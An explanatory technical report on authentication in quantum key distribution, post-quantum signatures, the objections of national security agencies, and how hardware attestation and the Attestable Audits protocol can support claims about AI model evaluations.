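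Cederlöf and Larsson showed how Eve might exploit even a little knowledge of the key. In the example modulo 7, suppose that her knowledge from an earlier session and the tag she has just seen rule out every key except those with a = 2 and a = 5. Both give the altered message the tag 6, so she can forge it without risk. Usually the tag will not narrow down the keys this far, so she does nothing and waits for another session. She may also be able to improve her odds by interfering with the photons, because this changes the message Alice has to authenticate.

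If Eve has ruled out a tenth of the keys in advance, her average chance of success per session rises only slightly, from ε to at most ε/0.9. But she can wait to attack until she is certain to succeed, so Alice and Bob never see a failed attempt. Cederlöf and Larsson therefore recommended an additional safeguard.

Abidin and Larsson (2011), in *Security of Authentication with a Fixed Key in Quantum Key Distribution*, raised a similar concern about key recycling. If Eve partly knows each one-time pad b, she learns something about the fixed value a from every tag, and authentication weakens with each session. Their upper bound on this loss grows exponentially with the number of sessions.

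Portmann replied with a proof in a composable framework. In such a framework, a protocol is ε-secure if nobody can tell it from an ideal version with an advantage of more than ε, whatever other protocols run alongside it. The output of one protocol can then serve as the input of another, and the failure probabilities simply add up. If Alice and Bob run s sessions with n tags each, all the keys they produce together differ from ideal keys by at most

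s(nε + ε′).

This also covers the waiting strategy, because it bounds the chance that Eve ever succeeds, whether or not anyone notices her attempts. Portmann concludes that the doubts about recycling are unfounded.

### How failures add up

With two tags per session and the forgery bound from the million-bit example, the tags contribute 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per session. The contribution of QKD itself depends on ε′:

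| Sessions | From the tags | From QKD, if ε′ = 10⁻⁹ | From QKD, if ε′ = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 billion | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

At one session per minute, Alice and Bob reach a million sessions in just under two years. If ε′ is 10⁻⁹, the chance that anything has gone wrong by then is at most about one in a thousand. After a billion sessions the bound reaches 1, and the proof no longer guarantees anything, even if Eve hasn't broken the system. Alice and Bob should therefore decide how many sessions they want to run before they choose ε′.

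A few more bits make the tags much stronger, so they need not be the weak point. De Lazzari and colleagues report that designers usually choose ε at least a hundred times smaller than ε′. If ε′ is 10⁻¹⁵, setting ε a hundred times smaller would lengthen the tags for a million-bit transcript from 64 bits to 71.

De Lazzari and colleagues disagree with Portmann about how errors accumulate in the ordinary scheme with two tags. In their calculation, the imperfection in one session's key affects the next session twice, once through each tag key, so the error bound roughly doubles every session. If ε′ is 10⁻⁹, their bound passes 1 after 30 sessions, while Portmann's is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Their own scheme uses a single key, and they count the linear growth of its bound as an advantage. They also say that the exponential bound does not prove the ordinary scheme insecure.

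Portmann's way of counting is more convincing because both tag keys come from the same string of QKD output, and ε′ measures how far that whole string is from an ideal one. The proof can therefore replace the string with an ideal one in a single step, which makes both tag keys perfect. The imperfection is counted only once, and the total grows linearly with either scheme.

### When only one party notices a failure

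Most security proofs for QKD assume that authentication always succeeds and that every message arrives on time. *Authentication in Security Proofs for Quantum Key Distribution* (Tupkary, Nahar and Tan, 2026) points out that no real channel behaves like this. An authentication tag lets Bob reject a message that Eve has altered, but Alice doesn't learn that he rejected it. Eve can also delay, reorder or block messages.

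Suppose Alice sends Bob the last message of a session, and Eve corrupts it. Bob aborts, while Alice believes they share a new key. A confirmation from Bob would not help, because Eve could block that instead, and then Bob would not know whether Alice had received it. This resembles the Two Generals Problem, in which two armies must agree on a time to attack, but no number of messages can guarantee agreement because the enemy may capture any messenger. Tupkary and colleagues expect that the impossibility carries over to QKD, though they have not proved it, and they know of no protocol that avoids one-sided aborts.

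The usual definition of security requires that Alice and Bob either both obtain the same secret key or both abort. No protocol can meet this definition over a real channel, because Eve can force a one-sided abort. Tupkary and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition from earlier work. It requires that any key a party accepts be secret from Eve, and that the two keys match if both parties accept. The total probability of failure must be at most ε. Under this definition, Alice might encrypt a message that neither Bob nor Eve can read, so it may not be enough for applications in which both parties must act together.

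Delays can let Eve learn the key, which is worse than leaving Alice and Bob without one. In one version of BB84, Bob confirms that the photons have arrived, and Alice then announces her bases. Eve can store the photons and send Alice a false confirmation. If Alice believes it, she announces her bases, and Eve can measure every photon in the correct basis and send Bob perfect copies. The error test does not detect her, and she knows every bit. Requiring a valid tag on the confirmation prevents this, because Eve cannot produce the tag before Bob sends the message. But a proof that assumes a fixed order of events does not show that a given system enforces that order.

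### Repairing the existing proofs

Tupkary and colleagues prove a theorem that saves researchers from redoing each proof. If a QKD protocol is ε-secure by the usual definition when authentication behaves perfectly, then it's also ε-secure by the weaker definition over a realistic channel, provided that Alice and Bob add a short exchange at the end:

1. Alice sends a fixed message that marks the end of the main protocol, and Bob waits for it.
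2. Each of them deletes their key if any message they received has failed authentication.
3. Bob tells Alice whether he still has a key.
4. If Alice has a key and Bob has said that he does too, she sends a final "accept". Otherwise she sends "abort" and deletes her key.
5. Bob keeps his key only if he receives Alice's "accept".

All of these messages carry authentication tags. If authentication fails anywhere in the main protocol, neither party gets a key, so Eve gains nothing. If it does not fail, every message arrived unaltered and after it was sent, which is the case the original proof covers. Only one party can end up with a key only if Eve blocks the final "accept", in which case Alice has a key and Bob does not.

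The theorem requires a channel in which every message either arrives unaltered or is flagged to the receiver as a failure. If Bob receives a supposed fifth message from Alice before she has sent her fifth, he must register a failure. Every message must also produce a result within a finite time, which each party can ensure with a local timer. Alice and Bob can approximate such a channel by using keys from their shared pool in a fixed order. If Eve swaps two messages, Bob checks each with the wrong key and rejects both.

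This model leaves out the small chance that Eve forges a tag, so Alice and Bob have to add that chance to the total. Tupkary and colleagues know of no published proof that tags provide exactly this kind of channel in a composable framework, but they expect that one can be found using Portmann's methods. The theorem applies to any two-party QKD protocol, but it does not cover announcements by an untrusted third party, which some protocols require.

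### Authenticating everything at the end

Tagging every message separately uses more key than tagging the whole transcript once, so many systems wait until the end of the session to authenticate all the messages together. Tupkary and colleagues extend their theorem to this delayed authentication. Alice sends Bob her full transcript, including when she sent or received each message, with a single tag covering all of it. Bob checks that the contents match his own record and that every message arrived after it was sent. He then returns an authenticated "accept" or "abort".

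This takes only two tags, but Alice and Bob need synchronised clocks and must store all their messages until the end. Bob speaks last in this version, so if Eve blocks his "accept", he has a key and Alice does not.

Alice cannot rely on the simpler method of sending only the tag of her transcript for Bob to compare with the tag of his own. If the transcripts include times, they never match, because a message always arrives a little later than it was sent. Without times, comparing the transcripts does not reveal the false confirmation in the BB84 example. Both transcripts show a confirmation followed by Alice's bases, since Eve can discard Bob's real confirmation when he sends it. Tupkary and colleagues construct a case of this kind in which each party sees the messages in the right order and Eve still learns the whole key.

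De Lazzari and colleagues' scheme has this form, since Alice sends only a tag and Bob compares it with his own. Their proof covers the tag and Bob's reply, but not the timing of messages during the session. A system using the scheme would therefore need separate protection against early messages. Tupkary and colleagues suggest that each sender could include the sending time in the message. Both transcripts would then contain the same times, and the receiver could check them against a local clock.

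### Running out of key

A tag uses up key even if the session fails. Eve sees each tag Alice sends, so Alice cannot reuse its one-time key for a different message. Eve can exploit this by letting the photons pass undisturbed and altering one classical message in every session. Alice and Bob then use up 256 bits each time without gaining any new key.

If they hold 200,000 bits in reserve, the reserve lasts through 781 failed sessions, or 13 hours at one per minute. With key recycling, it lasts twice as long. If they have only their first 256 bits, a single failure uses them up. Sessions can also fail without Eve. Cederlöf and Larsson note that error correction occasionally misses an error, and if the wrong bit later becomes part of a tag key, authentication fails.

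Eve learns no secrets this way. She could also stop QKD by cutting the fibre, but Alice and Bob could then repair it and continue with their remaining key. Once they run out of key, they can't authenticate the next session, even over a working fibre. They would need a new pre-shared key, delivered out of band, or another form of authentication such as digital signatures.

One-sided aborts can have a similar effect. If Alice adds a new key to her pool and Bob does not, their pools no longer match. If she then takes her next tag key from the new part, Bob will reject the tag no matter how many times she tries.

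Alice and Bob can protect themselves by keeping a reserve of older key that both have already used successfully, and by labelling each tag with the block of key it comes from. They can also wait longer after each failure, so that Eve needs weeks instead of hours to use up the reserve. If they see an excessive error rate before sending any tags, they can abandon the session without using any key. A persistent Eve can still eventually force them to send another courier, and the size of the reserve determines how long that takes.

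## Can digital signatures replace the pre-shared secret?

Alice and Bob can authenticate their first QKD session with digital signatures instead of a pre-shared key. Each needs an authentic copy of the other's verification key, which need not be secret, and both must assume that Eve cannot forge signatures. Several national security agencies object that anyone willing to assume this could also exchange keys by public-key cryptography, without QKD. The best reply is that the signatures have to resist forgery only until the session ends, whereas a public-key exchange has to resist attack for as long as the messages must stay secret.

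### The agencies' objection

The US National Security Agency publicly released its guidance on QKD on 26 October 2020 (NSA, 2020). The current text, in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, states that "source authentication requires the use of asymmetric cryptography or preplaced keys", where "asymmetric" means public-key. It adds that quantum-resistant cryptography can provide the same confidentiality, typically at lower cost and with better understood risks. The page is undated and mentions a March 2025 policy, but its passage on QKD still describes NIST's selection of post-quantum algorithms as unfinished, so the passage probably predates the first standards, which NIST published in 2024.

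In *Quantum networking technologies* (5 August 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees two ways to authenticate QKD. One is post-quantum cryptography, which can also agree keys. The other is pre-shared keys, which can work in some controlled environments but are hard to distribute and manage in a large system. NCSC will not support QKD for government or military use, and it advises other sectors not to rely on QKD alone.

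France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces took a similar view in their January 2024 *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*. They point out that if users authenticate QKD with post-quantum signatures, the authentication is only as secure as the signature scheme. They give priority to post-quantum cryptography and pre-shared symmetric keys, and see a use for QKD only in niche cases.

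The French agency ANSSI looks more closely at pre-shared keys in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, an undated paper that cites a 2021 NSA text. Users who have such keys could use them directly in AES, a standard cipher that protects large volumes of data with a 128- or 256-bit key. ANSSI finds this much easier to deploy than QKD, and comparably secure because practical QKD systems also use their keys in a cipher like AES. It mentions a 2019 protocol that provides forward secrecy with pre-shared keys, so someone who steals today's long-term key cannot decrypt earlier traffic.

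Under these positions, QKD has little use, because a user with a pre-shared key can already encrypt with it, and a user who trusts public-key cryptography can use that to exchange keys.

### Public-key exchange needs authentic keys too

A post-quantum key exchange in which Alice sends Bob a public key and he uses it to encrypt a random secret also fails if Eve can replace Alice's key with her own. Battarbee and colleagues therefore argue that the need for authentication doesn't count against QKD in particular. They are right, but this shows only that QKD is no worse than the post-quantum method in this respect, which isn't a reason to buy QKD equipment.

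In May 2020, QKD vendors and researchers responded to an earlier NCSC paper by calling the choice between QKD and post-quantum algorithms a "false dichotomy", because each can support the other (Quantum Communications Hub, *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper*, 2020). *On Post-Quantum Cryptography Authentication for Quantum Key Distribution* (Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller, 2025) describes one such combination, the Muckle protocols, which mix keys from classical, post-quantum and quantum methods into a single key. Eve has to learn all the original keys to learn the final one. Mixing doesn't help, however, if every method relies on the same signatures and Eve can forge them during the exchange.

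### Why a later break does not reveal old keys

The stronger reply concerns time. ANSSI explains that an eavesdropper on a classical key exchange already has all the information she needs and only has to solve a mathematical problem. For example, in a small Diffie–Hellman exchange, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks the secret number 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. Alice then divides 19⁶ by 23, Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which is their key.

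Eve records 8 and 19. Once she works out that Alice's secret was 6, she computes 19⁶ and gets the key too. She can't do this today with numbers hundreds of digits long, but her recording still determines the key, so she can find it whenever the computation becomes possible. A recording of a post-quantum exchange also determines the key, but recovering it means solving a different and presumably harder problem.

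A recording of BB84 contains the bases, the discarded test bits, the parities and the function for privacy amplification. Together these do not determine the key. Researchers had long taken it for granted that QKD keys would therefore outlast the signatures that authenticated them. Mosca, Stebila and Ustaoglu (2012), in *Quantum Key Distribution in the Classical Authenticated Key Exchange Framework*, proved it for BB84. In their model, Eve controls both lines during the session but cannot forge signatures. Afterwards she hands everything she has collected, including any stored quantum states, to an adversary with unlimited computing power. The argument runs as follows:

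1. During the session, Alice and Bob sign their messages. Eve cannot forge a signature, so each of them accepts only what the other really sent.
2. Eve can still do anything to the photons, but she can only listen to the classical channel. This is the situation that ordinary QKD proofs cover. Either Alice and Bob abort, or they obtain a key about which she knows almost nothing, whatever her computing power.
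3. Years later, Eve breaks the signature scheme and recovers Alice's private signing key. The old signatures depend only on this key and on messages she has already read. Neither gives her any new information about the bits that Alice encoded in the photons.
4. To profit from forgery, Eve would have had to deceive Alice or Bob before they accepted the key. She can impersonate them in new sessions but cannot go back and interfere with the old one.

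Someone may reasonably believe that a post-quantum scheme will stay secure until tonight but doubt that it will stay secure for thirty years. Trust in post-quantum signatures therefore doesn't make QKD redundant, contrary to the agencies' claim.

The argument assumes that nobody has broken the signature scheme before or during the session. Alice and Bob cannot check this, because someone who had broken it might keep quiet. They also need authentic verification keys, Eve must not learn their choices of basis in advance, and Alice's bits must stay secret permanently. Mosca and colleagues note that the entanglement-based protocol E91, by contrast, stays secure even if all of its random choices leak after the session.

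The equipment also has to behave as the proof assumes. A detector that leaks bits to Eve gives her the key without any forgery.

Finally, a message stays secret against unlimited computing power only if Alice encrypts it with a one-time pad. According to ANSSI, QKD typically produces between a few kilobits and a few megabits of key per second, which makes one-time-pad encryption 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than an ordinary cipher. If Alice uses the key in AES instead, the message is safe only for as long as AES is. Cryptographers expect AES to resist quantum computers, so she still avoids relying on a public-key exchange, but she could also avoid it with a pre-shared AES key.

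### Signing only the first session

Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller propose that Alice and Bob use signatures only for the first session. The key from each session then authenticates the next with Wegman–Carter tags. If someone breaks the signature scheme a day later, the chain of sessions is unaffected. But if Alice and Bob then run out of key, they need a courier or a different signature scheme to restart.

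The protocol first runs QKD without authentication. Alice and Bob then sign the record of what they announced, and each also sends a tag made with the new key. The tag prevents misbinding, an attack in which Eve lets Alice and Bob complete a session but replaces Alice's signature with her own. Bob would then believe he shares the key with Eve and attribute Alice's messages to Eve. Eve does not know the new key, so she cannot produce the tag that ties the key to her name.

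### Cost and equipment

Most of the agencies' other objections would apply even if the authentication problem were solved. NSA points out that QKD requires dedicated fibre or free-space transmitters, that it cannot be installed as software, and that its hardware is hard to upgrade or patch. The four European agencies add that it does not suit mobile devices.

Distance also limits QKD. ANSSI gives 20 decibels as a typical tolerable loss, at which one photon in a hundred arrives. Perfect fibre reaches that loss after 100 kilometres. Over 1,000 kilometres the loss would be 200 decibels, and a source emitting a billion photons per second would get one through about every 3,000 years. Ordinary networks use amplifiers, but an amplifier on a QKD link would be indistinguishable from an eavesdropper.

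Operators therefore join short links at trusted nodes, each of which agrees a separate key with each neighbour. A 1,000-kilometre route with a node every 100 kilometres has nine nodes between Alice and Bob, and any of them can read what Alice sends to Bob under these keys. Signatures between Alice and Bob do not prevent this, because a node gets the keys without forging anything. The NSA lists the cost of secure buildings and the risk from insiders among the drawbacks. Satellites can cover longer distances, but most current designs treat the satellite as a trusted node.

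Researchers have also broken commercial QKD equipment by exploiting its physical behaviour. The four European agencies mention one commercially used protocol that lacked an adequate security proof and later turned out to be insecure. When they wrote, no QKD protocol had gone through a standardisation process comparable to NIST's. The agencies and the NSA warn that Eve can halt key generation by disturbing the line.

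ANSSI also argues that spending on QKD should not come at the expense of defences against non-cryptographic attacks, which attackers today overwhelmingly use. For most organisations, this is a better reason to do without QKD than the objection about authentication. It is a weaker reason for someone who sends data over fibre between two nearby buildings and must keep it protected for decades. NSA leaves open a change of position if the limitations are overcome.

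### Pairwise secrets or a certificate authority

Signatures have a practical advantage in large networks. If any two of 1,000 users may want to run QKD with each other, every pair needs its own secret, since a shared one would let one member impersonate another. That makes

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

secrets, and a new member has to arrange 1,000 more.

With a certificate authority, each user registers once. Alice gives the authority an authentic copy of her verification key, for example in person, and receives a certificate for it along with the authority's key. She sends Bob the certificate with her first signed message, and he checks the certificate with the authority's key. Processor manufacturers certify the keys in their chips in the same way.

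A key distribution centre also needs only one set-up per user, but it works with shared secrets. Battarbee and colleagues compare the arrangements, which for 1,000 users come out as follows:

| | Pairwise secrets | Key distribution centre | Certificate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set-up | 499,500 secrets | 1,000 secrets | 1,000 registrations |
| Set-up for one more user | 1,000 secrets | 1 secret | 1 registration |
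| Must a central party be online? | no central party | yes | no |
| If Eve copies the central party's secrets | does not apply | she can read the traffic it has set up | she can impersonate users from then on |

The certificate authority becomes a trust anchor for all 1,000 users. If Eve obtains its private key, she can certify her own key as Alice's and attack any of the 499,500 pairs. She still has to attack during a session, and keys from earlier sessions remain safe.

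However, the figure of 499,500 is too high for the QKD networks that people can build today. Users need a pre-shared key only for each direct quantum link, and ANSSI considers linking every pair impractical except in small networks. If 1,000 users each have a link to one hub, they need only 1,000 pre-shared keys, but they all have to trust the hub. Mobile phone operators already distribute secret keys on this scale by installing them in SIM cards.

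### Lattice-based and hash-based signatures

Eve could forge RSA signatures if she had a large quantum computer. NIST has standardised two kinds of replacement, which rest on different assumptions.

ML-DSA is based on lattices, regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. Alice's verification key consists of a random matrix A and a vector t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret vectors with small entries. Without s₂, Eve could find s₁ by solving linear equations. The small errors that s₂ adds turn this into a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method, even on a quantum computer. To sign a message, Alice picks a random short vector y, rounds Ay, and hashes the result together with the message to get c. The signature is c and z = y + cs₁, and she starts again with another y if the vectors come out too long. Bob computes

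Az − ct = Ay − cs₂.

Since cs₂ is small, this rounds to the same value as Ay, so Bob obtains the same hash c and accepts.

Hash-based signatures need only a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In Lamport's original method, Alice chooses two random secrets, y₀ and y₁, for a one-bit message and publishes f(y₀) and f(y₁). To sign the bit 1, she reveals y₁, and Bob checks that f(y₁) matches the published value. Eve would have to invert f to sign a 0. For a longer message, Alice signs each bit of its 256-bit hash with a separate pair. She must not reuse these pairs for another message, because the first signature reveals half of the secrets. NIST's SLH-DSA avoids this restriction by using trees of hashes to place a very large number of such keys under one short verification key.

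| Scheme | What Eve would have to do | Verification key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2048 bits | factor a large integer | 0.3 kB | 0.3 kB |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | solve a lattice problem or break a hash function | 1.3 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Lamport, 256-bit values | break a hash function | 16 kB per message | 8 kB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | break a hash function | 0.03 kB | 7.9 kB |

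Hash-based signatures are larger than ML-DSA signatures but have fewer ways to fail, because ML-DSA relies on a hash function as well as on lattices. Hash-based signatures also weaken the agencies' objection further. Battarbee and colleagues explain that cryptographers generally think public-key encryption requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Someone who trusts hash functions but doubts lattices can therefore authenticate QKD, but has no comparable way to exchange keys over an open line.

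The signatures are small enough for a QKD session. One ML-DSA signature on Alice's transcript, plus a certificate containing her key and the authority's signature, takes about 6 kB. That adds about 5% to the roughly 125 kB of classical messages she sends in the million-photon example. With SLH-DSA, the overhead would be about 13%. Neither scheme uses up any secret key. Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller cite three earlier works that benchmarked post-quantum authentication on real or simulated QKD links, using NIST's algorithms or variants of them. Like their own protocol, all three run QKD first and authenticate the announcements afterwards.

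### How long must a signature scheme hold?

Two announcements in 2026 showed how suddenly confidence in a scheme can change. The first came on 28 July from Anthropic, a US AI developer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can check it by running the code and watching it recover keys and sign chosen messages. HAWK was only a candidate, and no production system was affected. Like ML-DSA, HAWK is based on lattices, but it relies on a different problem.

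The second announcement came on 5 December from Anthropic and another US AI developer, OpenAI (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies state that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had already informed the US government, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They do not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses affect encryption, signatures or both, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

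Three days earlier, NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up the same move. In its advisory, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports a further warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

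A weakness that existed all along but became known only recently does different damage depending on how people used the scheme:

| Use | How long the scheme must hold |
|---|---|
| Public-key exchange for a message that must stay secret for 30 years | until 30 years after the message |
| Signatures that authenticate a QKD session | until the session ends |
| Signature on a report that someone will check in ten years | until that check |

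For QKD, the assumption that Eve cannot break the signatures must hold from the publication of the oldest verification key in the chain to the end of the session. Eve can start work on a key as soon as she sees it, and a certificate authority may use the same key for years. Alice and Bob can replace their own keys often, but if Eve has recovered the authority's private key by the time of the session, she can certify false ones. Signing only the first session keeps this period as short as possible, and requiring both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature means Eve must break two schemes within it.

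A signed report needs the longest protection against forgery, because readers may rely on its signature at any later date. Once someone can recover the private key, they can backdate a new report by ten years and sign it. The signature will verify, and a reader without an authentic copy of the original or independent evidence of its date cannot tell the forgery from a genuine report.

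## What does an AI developer's attestation prove?

If the auditor holds the developer's real verification key and nobody has broken the signature scheme, a valid signature on "the model with hash H scored X on test T" proves that the developer made this statement, but not that it is true. The developer can add evidence by committing to one file of weights, running the test inside protected hardware and entering the result in a public register. Even then, the auditor still has to judge whether T is a good test.

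### Four stages of evidence

A signature alone commits the developer to the report, because the developer cannot plausibly deny signing it later. But an employee could type in any score, and the signature would still be valid.

The developer can also publish a signed hash of the weights before the test. This hash is a commitment: it fixes the file without revealing it, because a different file handed over later would not match the hash. However, outsiders still do not know whether these weights were used in the test or are used in the model offered to the public. An auditor also cannot use hashes to measure how differently two models behave, since even compressing a model changes its hash.

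A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can sign a report of the code it runs. Even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Running the test there can link the file to the score, because the processor signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip, so the developer can't just type in a score. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key.

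The developer could still run the test many times and show only the best result. If a model gets half the questions right on average and each run draws 500 new ones, the best of 20 runs will score about 54%. In *Attestable Audit*, a proposal for auditing private software, Imamura (2026) warns about such selective disclosure and recommends that the recipient specify the test configuration in advance.

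A public register, or transparency log, helps with part of this problem. Its operator can only add entries, and anyone can check that the old ones are still there. An entry shows that a report existed by a certain time and that everyone sees the same version. The developer can still leave out bad results, but if the rules require an entry before each run, others can notice that a result is missing.

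| Evidence | What a valid signature establishes | Whose key it rests on | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report signed by the developer | The developer made this statement | the developer's | that any test took place |
| Signed hash of the weights | The developer committed to one file | the developer's | that this file took the test or serves the public |
| Report signed by a TEE | Code with a known hash ran on the model with hash H and produced X | the chip manufacturer's | that the code is a sound test, and that the public gets the same model |
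| Entry in a public register | The report existed by this time, and everyone sees the same one | the register operator's, in addition to the others | that the report is true, and that the developer entered every result |

### A hardware attestation step by step

When a TEE signs a report, the recipient has to check both the signature and the software that the report describes. The usual procedure has five steps:

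1. **Measurement.** The chip hashes the software before running it.
2. **Challenge.** The party checking the machine sends it a random number, called a nonce.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with its private attestation key.
4. **Certificates.** The checking party follows a chain of certificates from that key to the manufacturer's root key.
5. **Comparison.** The checking party compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects from approved software.

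Measurement works in layers, because each piece of software starts the next. Permanent code in the chip measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's kernel before starting it. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe how a common security chip stores the results. Software cannot overwrite its registers but only extend them, by the rule

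new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

A malicious kernel cannot hide its presence, because the layer below adds the kernel's hash to the register before the kernel runs. The kernel would have to break the hash function to restore the expected value.

The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report for a machine that has since changed. If the signed report contains the nonce, the chip must have signed it after the checking party chose that number. The measurements may be older, because many systems take them only at start-up. An attacker who breaks in later through a software flaw leaves them unchanged. Thomas and colleagues note that Linux inside a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux outside one. Their main example uses a separate security chip instead of a TEE and also re-measures the running kernel. In that example, attestation reduces performance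 by about 1.3%.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) uses patents, driver code and experiments to reconstruct how the certificate check works on NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip. At start-up, the chip derives an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key. The verifier collects five certificates, for the attestation key, the individual device, the provisioner that certified it, the product model and NVIDIA's root. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

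The signed report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware. The checking party downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions in use. If any record does not match an allowed value, the chip fails the check.

### Who supplies what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, give names to the roles in this procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the document for information, not as a standard. In an audit of an AI model, the roles could be as follows:

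| Role | What it supplies | Who might fill it in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | evidence, meaning signed measurements | the server that runs the test |
| Endorser | certificates for the device's key | the chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | the expected measurements | the chip manufacturer for firmware, the software's author for everything else |
| Verifier owner | the rules for judging the evidence | the auditor or a regulator |
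| Verifier | a verdict on the evidence | the auditor, or a service the auditor trusts |
| Relying party | the decision to accept or reject | the auditor, a regulator or a user |

One company can fill several roles. NVIDIA both certifies its chips and supplies the reference values for their firmware. This adds little risk, since an auditor who distrusts NVIDIA could not rely on its chips anyway.

Letting the developer supply the reference value (the expected hash) for its own private test program is riskier. The auditor can confirm that the program with that hash ran, but relies on the developer for the hash itself. Imamura explains that with open-source software the auditor can build the program and compute its hash independently, provided that the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields exactly the same file. If the source is secret but the finished program is public,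 the auditor can still hash the program. If both are secret, the auditor has to take the developer's word for what the hash stands for.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a commercial service that uses these roles. Cohere, a developer of language models, runs a model for a business customer inside TEEs on a processor and a GPU. A proxy program on the customer's side refuses to send any data until the attestation has passed. The procedure depends on the processor:

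- On AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce and judges the evidence itself, with an NVIDIA service checking the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model.
- On Intel processors, a service run by Intel judges the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy checks. This is the passport model.

The TEE also creates an encryption key pair, and the signed evidence includes the public key. Otherwise, the operator of the host machine could forward genuine evidence with its own key and read everything the customer sends. This would be an impersonation attack like Eve's on QKD.

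Cohere writes the software and publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. It acknowledges in its documentation that attestation proves only which code is running and that the code "still has to be trustworthy". Cohere says the code is open source and reproducibly built, so customers can inspect it and recompute the measurements. This helps only if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, does so. The proxy is also Cohere's, so it needs inspection too. Intel offers evidence that its checking service runs unmodified code, but that evidence comes from Intel's own chips.

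This design shows a customer who can read the data. An auditor also wants to know how the model behaves, which requires attesting a test of the model.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for parties who do not trust each other. The model provider won't share its weights, and the auditor shares the test only with a regulator. Both use machines that belong to someone else. Users want to know whether the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

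The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and data. The protocol then has three steps:

1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The provider checks this attestation and sends the model encrypted with that key. The TEE compresses the model, returns it encrypted, and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
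2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE receives the encrypted model from the provider and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads these attestations and accepts the provider's model only if its hash matches. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show it to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

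The printed pseudocode for the audit step includes the hashes of the model and the test in the attested data, but leaves out the score. If an implementer followed it exactly, someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits each. Besides MMLU, they ran 500 prompts each from XSum, which tests the summarising of documents, and ToxicChat, which contains messages that may provoke toxic replies. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor using the same number of cores, an ordinary machine at the same hourly price, and a GPU running the uncompressed model:

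| | Enclave | Same cores | Same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in these tests. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small score differences among the first three columns to random sampling of the model's answers.

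The enclave was about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same cores, and it cost 2.2 times as much because it required a larger machine. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but the same prices show that this compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

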